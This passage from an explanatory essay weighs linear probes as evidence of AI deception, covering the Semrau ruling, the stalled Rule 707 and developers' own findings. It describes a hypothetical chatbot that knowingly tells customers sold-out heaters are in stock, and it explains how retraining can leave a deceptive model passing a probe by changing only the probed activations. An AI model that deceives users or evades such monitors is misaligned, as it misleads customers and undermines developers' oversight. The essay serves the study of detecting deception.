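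The court also worried that jurors might defer to a lie detector instead of judging a witness for themselves. This concern applies less to a chatbot, which isn't testifying, but jurors could still give too much weight to a probe's result if a developer's engineer used it to support the claim that the model "honestly believed" its false answer.

Courts could still admit such evidence after *Semrau*. The appeals court asked only whether the trial judge had abused his discretion, and it limited its review to the research in the record. Stanford Law School's *Hot News! 6th Circuit Affirms in US v. Semrau* (2012) called the decision right "at least based on what we know now".

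### The stalled rule on AI evidence

In American federal courts, Rule 702 requires expert testimony to rest on sufficient data and reliable methods. The rule doesn't clearly apply if someone introduces a machine's output with no expert to explain it, for example through a technician who only operated the machine. A federal advisory committee proposed Rule 707, which would hold such output to the same requirements.

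The public comments were mixed. The National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* describes objections that the rule would cover routine evidence such as location data, and that poorer litigants couldn't afford the experts. Furman's *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2026) records that the committee revised the draft in May 2026 but decided not to advance it before hearing from specialists. When it met them on 15 October, they had difficulty separating AI-generated conclusions from the ordinary use of software, as Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026) reports. By early November, officials were "inching toward mothballing" the project, according to Overley's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* (2026). Even if they revive it, the rule is years away, since Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls*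 (2026) estimated in May that no version could take effect for more than three years.

The delay makes little difference to probes, because anyone offering a probe result would almost certainly need an expert to explain it, and Rule 702 would then apply anyway. The draft is still a useful guide to what judges might ask. Under its explanatory note, they should consider whether anyone has validated the system in circumstances similar to the case, whether others can reproduce the output, and whether independent evaluators have had access. Under the same note, a court should usually exclude a result if nobody can explain how the system reached it, unless an expert can show how the system was trained and that validation studies found a low error rate.

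A linear probe is partly explainable by this standard. An expert could write out its formula and show how each number contributed to the probe's output, but would find it much harder to explain why the model's activations had the values they did, or why a direction that separates true sentences from false ones should be taken to show what the model believes.

### Findings that developers make for themselves

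A developer deciding whether to release or retrain a model isn't bound by rules of evidence, and it often doesn't need to show that the model deceived anyone. If a chatbot keeps telling customers that sold-out heaters are in stock, that is reason enough to withdraw it. But if the developer announces that the model deceived people, it is also making a claim about what the model believed and was trying to do.

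Behavior can support part of that claim. A developer can compare its product's answers under pressure with its answers to neutral questions, as the MASK benchmark does. If the chatbot gives the right stock figures to the warehouse and the wrong ones to customers, ignorance is an unlikely explanation, but the chatbot might be following an instruction that the developer has overlooked.

The model's written reasoning can provide evidence of the missing aim. For example, a chatbot might write that the customer will leave if she learns the heater has sold out, so it will tell her the heater is available. This is the closest evidence to a confession because it includes both the contrary belief and the purpose of the falsehood. But the absence of such a statement proves little, as Claude 4 Sonnet's explanations of its hiring decisions showed.

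Internal readings are most useful when the written reasoning contains no evidence about deception. To support a deception finding, the developer would have to show that the probed state helps produce the false answer, for instance by editing the state and checking whether the answer changes. The developer should also avoid Laken's mistake of repeating a test until the result is favorable. It could do this unintentionally by retraining a model until the probe stops flagging its statements. The model might have become honest, or the training might have changed only the activations that the probe reads. To tell which, the developer would need evidence it hadn't used in training, such as a new probe or new conversations in which a false answer would be advantageous.
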